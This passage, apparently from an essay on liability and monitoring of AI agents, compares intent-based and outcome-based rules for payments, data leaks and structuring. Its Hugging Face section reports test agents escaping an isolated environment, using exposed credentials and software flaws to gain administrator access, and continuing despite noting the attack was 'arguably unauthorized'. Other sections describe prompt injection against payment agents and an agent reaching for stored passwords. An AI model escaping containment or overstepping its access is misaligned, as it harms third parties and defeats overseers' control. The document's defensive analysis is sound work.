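The comparison is limited, though, because Coscia's programs followed conditions someone had written, while a language model can come up with a method nobody specified. The owner who asked for less paperwork did not request anything like a decoy. The agent's design would reveal little about her intent, so the case would depend on what she knew.

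### When the principal did not ask

People sometimes avoid learning a fact so that they can later deny having known it. US courts call this wilful blindness and can treat it as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the test in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a French firm's deep fryer from a model sold abroad without US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him what it had copied, and he did not find the French firm's patent.

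The Court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate action to avoid learning it. Pentalpha's silence towards its own lawyer helped to meet the second requirement. It is not enough for a defendant to be reckless, knowing only of a substantial, unjustified risk, or negligent, not knowing what they should have known.

The shop owner would meet this test if, for example, the agent's first daily summary mentioned avoiding a form, she guessed what that meant, and she switched the summaries off. Never opening them would probably not be enough. People often let software run unsupervised, so not reading a log is weak evidence that someone feared what was in it. Wilful blindness can substitute for knowledge but not for purpose, so to convict her of structuring, prosecutors would still have to show that she wanted to avoid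 the form.

In a larger company, several people may each hold part of the relevant knowledge. *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a First Circuit case, involved a customer, James McDonough, who withdrew more than 10,000 dollars in cash on 31 occasions. Each time he handed one teller several cheques, each for less than 10,000 dollars, and the bank filed no report until it received a subpoena. McDonough and two head tellers were acquitted, but the jury convicted the bank.

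The judge had told the jurors that the bank knew whatever its employees together knew through their work. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a second knew another part, the bank knew both. The jurors could find that the bank had acted wilfully if one employee had done so, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The bank objected that this punished it for poor internal communication, but the appeals court approved the instructions. The jurors also heard more direct evidence from a teller, who testified that a head teller had once deliberately not reported McDonough because he was "a good customer".

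Suppose the furniture shop belongs to a chain. One employee sets the agent's goal, a second knows about the bank's reports, and a third reads a log in which the agent explains that it splits deposits to avoid them. Under the instructions in the Bank of New England case, the chain is treated as knowing all of this. If nobody reads the log, the chain's position is less clear, because the ruling was about what employees know, not what software records. The chain might show flagrant indifference if it ignored repeated warnings from the agent, but probably not if it left a single log entry unread.

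### Should the law look for intent at all?

These rules all depend on someone's state of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that if liability depends on intention, people might escape it by using AI, because current AI agents do not have intentions in the way people do.

Two remedies have been proposed, both based on existing law. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The law on deliberate injuries similarly treats someone who knows that an act is almost certain to injure as if he wanted the injury. The other is to require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and use the program, whatever they intended. Under either remedy, people and companies would bear the responsibility, and a principal could not reduce its duty by replacing a human agent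 with software.

The law often considers a person's actual state of mind in order to protect freedom. For example, the Supreme Court required proof that a person prosecuted for online threats understood how the threats would be received, partly because people afraid of a mistaken prosecution might also hold back lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin's main argument is that today's AI programs have no freedom to protect and cannot be frightened out of speaking.

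They apply their proposal to defamation and copyright, not to bank reports, but it would help with the owner who did not ask. A court could ask whether a reasonable owner who knew about the reports would have foreseen that "as little paperwork as possible" might lead an agent to avoid them, instead of requiring proof of what she wanted. She might answer that nobody could have predicted three deposits of 9,500 dollars. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by autonomous agents, rejects AI developers' similar defence that the exact chain of events was too novel to foresee.

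However, the presumption of intent works badly for the honest owner. Anyone who knows the rule can foresee that deposits of $9,500 will not lead to a report, so the law would presume that her agent intended to avoid one. That would remove the distinction between purpose and side effect that the structuring law depends on. The argument about freedom also applies to her, even if it does not apply to the software, because she might stop following her insurer's limit to avoid looking guilty. A duty of reasonable care would treat her more fairly, because she could meet it by keeping the policy and a note of why she set the limit.

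Congress wrote the purpose requirement into the structuring offence, so a court could not simply replace it with a duty of care. Congress could change the law. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 Senate bill that would have made people liable for certain breaches of securities law without proof of intent, unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent the breaches.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more willing to treat an agent's own conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which agents kept pursuing goals and formed strategies, and propose factors for deciding when a particular area of law should treat such conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate this question from whether an AI system is a legal person. Under this approach, a court might attribute the purpose revealed by a rerun to the company that used the agent. That seems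 easier to justify for a fine than for a prison sentence, since it doesn't require any human to have had that purpose.

Another possibility is to make the agent itself obey the law, as *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes. Such an agent would not split deposits to help the owner avoid a report, and would refuse the guilty owner if she explained her reason. But it could not recognise the crime if she gave it only a number, and the thief could still lie to it.

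All of these approaches except the last need a person or company to hold responsible. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that the problem is enforcement, not whether AI should have legal personhood. Corporations and other non-human legal persons have always acted through people the authorities can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no identifiable person in that role. A duty of care does little if nobody can find out who set the agent to work.

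### What authorisation records can prove

Authorisation records address part of that problem by linking an agent's actions to someone who approved them. The most elaborate are the signed mandates in AP2, the standard for purchases by agents. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised the purchase, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the money that the user authorised the payment. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of the merchant's signed offer, so nobody can use an approval for 12 chairs to buy a television.

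If the user is present, she approves the final versions of both mandates. Otherwise, the agent signs them with its own key, within limits she approved in advance. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and the limits. Receipts then record whether the purchase went through.

According to *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), the signatures, keys and expiry dates in AP2 are designed to guarantee that nobody has altered a mandate, that it comes from the right party and that it is still valid. But they do not guarantee that the approval was well informed. Aviv and colleagues point out that an attacker can give the agent false information before it signs, and the result is a valid mandate for something the user did not want.

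A mandate also doesn't record why its limits were set. A mandate that let an agent buy the 12 chairs in orders of up to 500 dollars would look the same whether someone chose that limit as a convenient batch size or to keep the purchase from the director. Other payment protocols record less. In x402, according to *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), the agent signs each payment. The signature shows that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment, but not what limits the owner had set.

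Card networks also issue credentials that identify agents. Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive* describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in October 2025, as a way to check that an agent is genuine using signed web requests. AP2, by contrast, is meant to record what was bought, for whom and on what conditions. A credential like Visa's can stop a thief's script from posing as a known shopping agent, but it does not show what the customer asked for, and a dishonest customer's agent can carry a genuine one.

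A delegation log records who gave an agent each instruction and which agents it passed work to. It comes closest to showing motive, because people sometimes explain their instructions. In the deceived agent's case, it would show that the 10,000-dollar limit came from an email, not from the owner. In the case of the owner who did not ask, it would show that she mentioned paperwork but never mentioned reports.

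However, a log contains only what passed through the system. The guilty owner could tell a colleague her real reason in person and give the agent only the number. Whoever keeps the log may also be able to change it. In the Huntress case, the intruder deleted system logs from the developer's computer. A copy made before the first deposit and held by another company would be much better evidence than an explanation the owner gave after the bank called.

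### Why a label should not exempt an agent

A guilty owner's agent can carry a valid credential as easily as an honest owner's. If a bank responded to records like these by no longer checking agents with valid credentials, it would avoid many false alarms, but it would also stop checking the guilty owner's agent.

At the invented bank described earlier, guilty owners could escape the rule by switching to agents, which would also change what an agent label indicates. Before the switch, agents run about 10 per cent of both honest and guilty accounts, so the label is not evidence of guilt or innocence. Only about one agent-run account in 1,000 is guilty, so exempting these accounts looks fairly safe.

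Now suppose the bank exempts labelled agents from the rule and the other 90 per cent of guilty owners switch to them. About one in 100 agent-run accounts then has a guilty owner, ten times the earlier share. The label is now evidence of guilt, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, because all guilty owners use labelled agents and only a tenth of honest owners do. The rule still applies to accounts run by people, where it flags about 450 honest customers and no guilty ones.

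Some offenders would not know about the exemption or would not trust an agent with their money, but the owners with the most to hide would have the most reason to switch to using one. A label would not protect against the thief either, because an agent keeps its credential when someone deceives it.

A narrower allowance would be safer. If the insurer confirms that it covers only 10,000 dollars per trip, the bank can give less weight to the fact that the furniture shop's deposits fall just below that amount, and review the decision when the insurance policy changes. It can keep its other checks, such as where the money goes next. The bank can also still use the credential to identify which business the agent belongs to and whom to ask about the deposits.

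## Should monitors judge outcomes instead of motives?

A bank can ask one furniture shop's insurer about a cash limit, but it cannot investigate every deposit just under 10,000 dollars this way. Automated monitors mostly have to work with data that do not include anyone's reasons. One proposal is for monitors to judge what happened and whether anyone permitted it, instead of guessing at reasons.

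Under this proposal, the monitor bases automated alerts on results that someone has decided to limit, such as the total paid to one supplier, rather than on patterns that dishonest people tend to produce. When a result exceeds its limit, the monitor checks for an authorisation record that covers it. If there is none, a person reviews the case and considers motive only if it would change what to do next.

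A simple test separates outcome rules from intent rules. Write x and y for two series of actions, and R(x) and R(y) for their results. A rule is an outcome rule if

R(x) = R(y) implies alert(x) = alert(y)

One order for $1,440 and three orders for $480 each buy the same 12 chairs from the same supplier, so an outcome rule has to treat them alike. A rule that flags payments just under $500 is not an outcome rule, because it flags the three orders but not the single one.

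### Three rules rewritten

| Pattern an intent rule looks for | Result an outcome rule checks | Information the outcome rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Payments just under a limit | The total one principal pays one payee over a period | All the principal's payments, including those in progress |
| A second tool after a block | What the computer installed, read or sent | Where files came from, and records of credentials read and connections made |
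| Unusually many files opened | Whether data left its permitted place | Labels on the data and a list of permitted destinations |

The payment rule adds up what a principal has paid or promised one payee over the last W days, counting every employee and agent. If this total is S, a new payment of a dollars goes ahead when

S + a ≤ L

where L is the most the principal allows without approval.

Suppose the company buying the chairs sets L at 500 dollars and W at 30 days. The first order brings the total to 480 dollars and goes through. The second would bring it to 960, so the payment system holds both it and the third order and checks for an approval. If the director has already approved all 12 chairs, the record covers 1,440 dollars to this supplier and both orders proceed. If the director knows nothing about them, they wait. The two cases look the same on a list of payments, but the rule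 and the approval record together distinguish them.

The rule can fail if the company counts payments the wrong way. If it kept a separate total for each agent, three agents could buy four chairs each. If it counted only completed payments, three orders that arrived together could all pass, because the total would be zero at each check. A supplier with two bank accounts has to count as one payee. Duplicate charges from retries should count too, since the money has left the account whatever the cause.

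Some companies already use rules of this form for other spending. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a system that controls what employees spend on language models. Each rule sets a spending limit for a group of users on a model or family of models over a given period. In one example, the system sends a warning at 90 per cent of the limit and blocks further use at 100 per cent. Rules are on by default, because otherwise someone could forget to enable a cap and nobody would notice. A warning reveals the limit, which would undermine a rule meant to catch people who deliberately stay under it. Here the warning does no harm, because the company only wants spending to stay under the limit.

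A monitor can log a switch between download tools without raising an alert, then check the result. The agent that Sophos saw trying one Windows tool after another was fetching Python from its official site, so an outcome rule would not have raised an alert. The intruders in the Huntress case also changed methods, but then stole login keys and set up ways back in, both of which a monitor can detect. If company policy forbids the download itself, the arrival of the file is the outcome, and the rule raises an alert even if the file is harmless.

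Elastic similarly recommends that monitors "separate volume from outcome" in its account of the developer's Mac on which an agent opened a tunnel to the internet. One of its rules records every program that an AI tool starts, including routine ones, and these records surged the day before the tunnel appeared. Elastic treats them as background until secrets, a tunnel or a program that survives a restart shows up. During the session, a script contacted a login page repeatedly until it got an answer, which resembles malware reporting to its controller, and some of its status messages were in Cyrillic. Both details looked sinister, but neither affected what was exposed. A separate rule fired because the agent had installed something permanent, which was a good reason to investigate whoever had asked for it.

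For bulk access, the monitor checks where data goes instead of how much someone reads. The accountant's agent that opens 4,000 invoices in ten minutes raises no alert if its report stays in the finance department's folder. Of the two employees who had agents collect customer records, one for a sales report and one for a competitor, only the second triggers the rule, when the file leaves the company.

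*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) tested a check of this kind on agents that handle private data. In one attack, an outsider asks the agent to fill in its part of a shared document, so the agent does not recognise the task as a request for information. The check tracks private data and, just before releasing it, compares the destination with the rules. It worked about equally well with three different models, because the model does not decide whether the check runs.

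It is harder to establish what a text contains, such as whether an agent that read 4,000 invoices included a confidential price in the one page it wrote. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that tracking data through a language model's output remains difficult, and that strict rules will probably block harmless work. In its simulations, more densely connected systems of agents lost less work. *APPA* (2026) proposes avoiding some of this loss by having the agent start a temporary branch to read untrusted material. The branch can return only an answer in a restricted format, so the main agent keeps its permissions.

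Reading some data is harmful in itself. A hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's medical record has done wrong even if the record never leaves the hospital, so the rule has to cover who may open the record as well as where it may go.

### What monitors gain by ignoring motive

A monitor can apply an outcome rule without inferring what an agent is thinking. In *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) tested how much such a rule helps against people who try to talk an agent into misdirecting money. Participants in a public contest with prizes attacked a payment agent in a simulated bank, and Uchibeke then replayed 4,371 of their attempts on 14 models. In the three set-ups that allowed payments only to listed recipients, agents without an outside check paid an unlisted recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs. When software compared each recipient with the list, this happened in none of 69,297 runs, and 25,370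 of those runs still included a successful payment.

In 112 of the 140 failures, the attacker had pasted in a fake message saying that the recipient had passed verification. This did not affect the check, which used only the recipient's address and not the conversation. Uchibeke also had two language models read the transcripts and decide whether a forbidden transfer had taken place. One found 99.1 per cent of the transfers confirmed by the payment records, and the other found only 64.4 per cent. Judging motive would presumably have been harder than judging whether a transfer had taken place.

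The zero is unsurprising, because a correctly configured list cannot approve a recipient who is not on it. Uchibeke's company also makes the check. Every request came from an attack, so the experiment could not measure false positives, and Uchibeke warns that "a permitted payment is not an acquittal", since a listed recipient can still receive money for a false reason. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test of split payments, in which checks on single payments mostly missed the splitting, a running total caught it, and a language model acting as judge was erratic.

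Outcome rules also apply equally to people and agents. A company can count a clerk's orders and an agent's orders towards the same total without working out who placed which. A dishonest manager therefore gains nothing by handing the job to software. At the invented bank that exempted agents, guilty owners had a reason to switch to them. Outcome rules may still burden agents more, because an agent that works faster than a clerk will reach the same limit sooner.

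### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Judging outcomes also catches harm that nobody meant to cause. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off and the agents supposedly cut off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on difficult tasks found a way out and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. They got in using login details they found exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's software.

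OpenAI's technical report states that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of those systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions over four and a half days, an average of nearly three a minute. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to hold test problems and solutions.

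Hugging Face contained the intrusion before it knew who was responsible or why. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that the company's monitoring software had connected scattered signals into evidence of a single break-in. Staff closed the entry points, replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and informed law enforcement, none of which required knowing the motive. When staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead used an openly available model on their own machines.

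Both companies later concluded that nobody had acted maliciously. OpenAI (2026) described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

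Some of the agents recognised the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but cited the goal as a reason to continue. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task, but kept going because they wrongly believed that the test also checked how they had found it. An investigator would be unlikely to guess this motive, and Hugging Face had to replace the stolen credentials whatever the motive was.

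An innocent explanation can end an inquiry too soon, as happened at OpenAI. On 27 June, a security tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found that agents were using an internal server to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. They were right about the source of the activity, but OpenAI had not intended agents to use the server this way, so checking whether the activity was authorised would have given them a reason to intervene. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents regained internet access the next day.

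In its analysis of the intrusion, Elastic recommends "outcome-first" detection and lists four results to watch for: a server program starting a command shell or a download tool, something collecting credentials, someone using those credentials in an unusual way, and a new program contacting an unusual destination. Elastic would keep the rules that detect these results switched on even for approved agents. It sells the rules and only matched them to published descriptions of the intrusion, so its analysis is not evidence that they would have stopped the intrusion.

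*AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (Schuett, 2026) concludes from the incident that companies should treat agents as insiders. Two of the measures this involves, narrow permissions and a record of which agent did what, fit well with judging outcomes. Behavioural baselines, the other main tool against insiders, have so far worked poorly on agents.

### A spending cap that blocked ordinary requests

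Outcome rules can also stop work that nobody objects to. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated payment system in which a program pays 10 dollars for each request to a data service. Before completing a payment, the system checks that the day's spending will stay within 100 dollars. The paper reports six scenarios run with and without this policy, including ordinary use, overspending and two kinds of attack.

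The spending policy reduced total spending from 550 to 400 dollars, or 27 per cent. However, 100 of the 150 dollars saved came from the ordinary scenario, where the system blocked 20 of 40 requests because the budget had run out. The other 50 came from the overspending scenario. The two attacks, one reusing an old payment token and the other presenting an invalid one, failed every time with or without the policy.

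Uddin and colleagues report a success rate of 52.8 per cent for "legitimate requests", but this is a simple average over all six scenarios, including the two attacks, which were supposed to fail. The success rate for ordinary use alone was 50 per cent. They describe the blocking as intentional, which is fair, since half the ordinary requests in each run were enough to use up the budget.

A different budget would not have separated good spending from bad. Each run of ordinary use would have cost 200 dollars without a limit, and each run of overspending only 150. Any daily budget that allowed all the ordinary requests would therefore have allowed all the overspending too. What the policy provides is a guarantee about the size of the loss:

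total of accepted payments ≤ budget

This holds whether the cause is a thief, a software bug or a badly worded instruction. It doesn't show which payments were worth making, and a bug that uses up the budget in the morning will block useful work in the afternoon.

Authorisation records can reduce this problem, as they did for the chairs, but only if someone keeps them up to date. Sending every exception to a person creates a different problem. *APPA* warns that compulsory approvals make agents less useful and lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. A director who has to release 60 held orders a day may release one that should have been stopped.

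### Late alerts, failed attempts and patient offenders

An outcome rule can fire too late to prevent the damage. A payment monitor can avoid this by calculating the result before the payment goes through, as APEX does when it adds a proposed payment to the day's total. A check on outgoing data can work the same way. This is harder with a stolen password, because the thief already has it by the time a monitor sees someone use it. A company then needs rules for earlier results, such as a program reading the password store.

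The alert that led OpenAI to its agents came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face ended. The agents had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment on 8 July, three days before they entered Hugging Face. That access was already a forbidden outcome, and an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May. A rule that stopped the test whenever an isolated agent reached the internet would have stopped it before the intrusion, provided the rule had reliable data on the agents' connections.

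Reading the agents' reasoning might also have worked. OpenAI states that its current system for this would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, knowing what had happened, so the result might have been less clear at the time. The result is still a good reason for a company to monitor its own agents' reasoning as well as the outcomes of their actions. Outcome rules are a useful backup because an agent can break in somewhere without mentioning it in its reasoning.

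Failed attempts are a more serious gap in outcome rules. In another of Elastic's cases, an agent running in Cursor tried to extract decrypted login tokens from a Mac's password store, and security software blocked it. Because nothing got out, a strict outcome rule would not have flagged the attempt, but the company would want to know about it before the next one succeeded. The solution is to count an attempt at a forbidden result as an event, and to judge it by what it would have done had it succeeded.

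Repeated attempts are still poor evidence of malice. In one set-up, Uchibeke instructed agents to use the payment tool although they had no permission to pay anyone. In 4,960 runs, they made 9,385 payment calls, and the check refused them all. The agents were following instructions, and many tried again after a refusal. A reviewer who saw only the refused calls might have suspected an attack, but reading the instructions would have shown what needed fixing.

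Offenders can stay under any spending limit by spreading out their payments. If the limit is 500 dollars per supplier in 30 days, a dishonest employee could send about 6,000 dollars a year to one fake supplier, or 60,000 to ten of them. A yearly limit and a combined limit for all new suppliers would reduce this, but tighter limits also catch more honest spending. An office that buys 150 dollars of coffee a week from one supplier passes 500 dollars in the fourth week, so it would need a standing approval. The period also matters, because a daily budget of 100 dollars that resets at midnight lets someone spend 200 dollars within a few minutes, which a limit on the total over the last 24 hours would prevent.

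These limits restrict how much a patient thief can take, but to find him, a company still needs intent signals, such as invoices from one supplier that always come to 490 dollars. The company can use these signals to choose cases for an occasional audit instead of blocking payments.

Outcome rules cannot simply replace intent rules for offences defined by purpose, such as structuring. The government could make splitting deposits pointless by requiring a report whenever someone deposits more than 10,000 dollars in cash within a week. The man with three deposits of 9,500 dollars would then be reported whatever his reasons. But a shop that deposits 2,000 dollars a day, six days a week, would be reported every week too. Honest shopkeepers would no longer be suspected of evading reports, but far more of them would be reported. People who dislike the government keeping records of their lawful business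 would reasonably call this worse.

Calculating a total can also require data from several firms. If a customer deposits 9,500 dollars at each of three banks, none of them sees the sum. The same problem slowed the investigation of the intrusion. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials. Until then, Hugging Face had not identified the source of the intrusion, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not whom they had affected.

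Banks could share more data, though this would reduce their customers' privacy somewhat. A principal can monitor its own agents better, because it can see all their payments and has a strong reason to add them up. Outcome rules are therefore more useful to companies that want to control their own agents than to a bank whose customer wants to avoid detection.

### Which design suits blocking, reporting and punishment?

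The table compares three monitors. One uses only intent signals, and another uses only outcomes. The third follows the full sequence: it checks the outcome, then authorisation, and considers motive only on review.

| Case | Intent signals only | Outcomes only | Outcome, authorisation, then motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 chairs, approved in advance | Flags all three orders | Holds two orders | Lets all three through |
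| 12 chairs, never approved | Flags all three orders | Holds two orders | Holds two until the director decides |
| A manager sets the cap to avoid the director | Flags all three orders | Holds two orders | Holds two, and a reviewer asks who set the cap |
| A blocked attempt to read passwords | May flag it | Misses it unless the rule counts attempts | Records it for review if the rule counts attempts |
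| A slow theft below every total | May flag it | Misses it | Misses it without an occasional audit |

Judging by intent signals alone gives the same result in all three versions of the chair story. Judging by outcomes alone does too, but the error does less harm because holding an order doesn't accuse anyone. The three versions get different results only under the sequence, which still depends on accurate records and a reviewer who can find out why the manager set the cap.

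Outcome and authorisation are usually enough to decide whether to block an action. A payment system has to decide in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to investigate motive, and it can release a held payment later. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, works roughly this way. It runs eight checks on each request, automatically approves those that pass, and sends the rest to review. However, an agent can have several policies, and the system approves a payment if any one of them allows it. With separate policies for ten suppliers, each allowing 100 dollars, the agent could spend 1,000 dollars. To cap the total, a company would need a limit that no individual policy can override.

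Some behavioural signals are still useful alongside authorisation checks. A thief with a stolen card number can make a payment that appears to be within the cardholder's limits. An unfamiliar device is a reason to check who is paying, rather than why, and the bank can ask the cardholder to confirm the payment.

Whether a report requires evidence of motive depends on its purpose. A report on a large cash total doesn't, and the bank's software can prepare it automatically. A suspicious activity report requires at least a reason to suspect wrongdoing. An outcome can bring a case to a reviewer's attention, but the reviewer then has to consider explanations such as an insurance limit. If banks reported every result above a threshold as suspicious, investigators would receive the same false alarms that the banks had hoped to avoid.

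Punishment requires the most evidence about motive, and the motive must be a person's. A company can make its agent's owner repay money, or revoke the agent's permissions, because of what the agent did. Imprisoning someone on the same basis would treat a guilty manager and an honest one alike.

Schneier on Security asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It compares the intrusion with the Morris worm, a 1988 program that spread across the early internet and was also an escaped experiment. Prosecutors proved that the worm's author, Robert Morris, had intended to access other people's computers without permission. OpenAI's accounts do not identify anyone who intended its agents to enter Hugging Face. A prosecutor would therefore have to look at what OpenAI's staff knew, starting with the people who saw the alert on 27 June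 and let the test continue.
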